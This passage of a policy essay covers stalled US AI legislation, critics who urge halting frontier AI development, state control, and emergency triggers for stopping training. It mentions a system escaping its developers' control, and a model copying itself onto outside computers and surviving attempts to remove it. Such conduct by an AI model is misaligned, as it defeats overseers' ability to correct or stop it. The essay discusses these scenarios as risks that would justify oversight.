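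None of this was close to becoming law in the autumn. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported little agreement in Congress while Trump opposed regulation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 would have to be reintroduced. Leicht argued for passing something quickly because officials could gain a good deal of power while a new Congress settled in.

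### Are these safeguards too weak?

Some people think these measures are far too weak for the danger. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online companion argue that a system much more capable than people could kill everyone if its developers lost control of it. Aircraft crash one at a time, so an investigation board can help people learn from each crash. The disaster these writers expect would leave nobody to learn from it, so they want governments to stop the most advanced AI development before it happens.

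Some people who fear misuse may also prefer direct state control, through licences for every large training run or a single national project. When an official asks whether a hostile state could copy a model or get past its safeguards, a company can usually say only that doing so would be difficult or take time. Leicht thinks intelligence officials will not accept such answers, and that their questions are fair. Once anyone can download a model's weights, no auditor or expiry date can make them secret again.

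Either course would still need the safeguards. A state project would need someone outside it who could find a fault and stop the work, as the Navy's safety office can with a submarine. Otherwise it could hide its faults, as the Soviet reactor ministry did. A halt would depend on inspectors, incident reports and employees willing to reveal secret training runs. Other countries would also have to join, and they would want more than official assurances that the laboratories had stopped.

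The critics are right, though, that reporting a danger doesn't remove it. Most of these proposals would produce more information, but only a few would let anyone act on it. A halt could also meet the conditions in Floyd's theory if the danger is as likely as the critics believe and milder measures can't reduce it, and it might become a duty once ordinary politics had failed. The disagreement is about how likely the danger is, and whether a halt would hold or would let a less careful country take the lead.

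Governments could settle part of that disagreement in advance. Wasil and colleagues suggest that emergency plans name the events that would trigger them. A government that rejects a halt today could still publish the findings that would change its mind, such as a model that copies itself onto outside computers and survives attempts to remove it. It could also give a civilian agency the legal power to stop training when an independent evaluator confirms such a finding.
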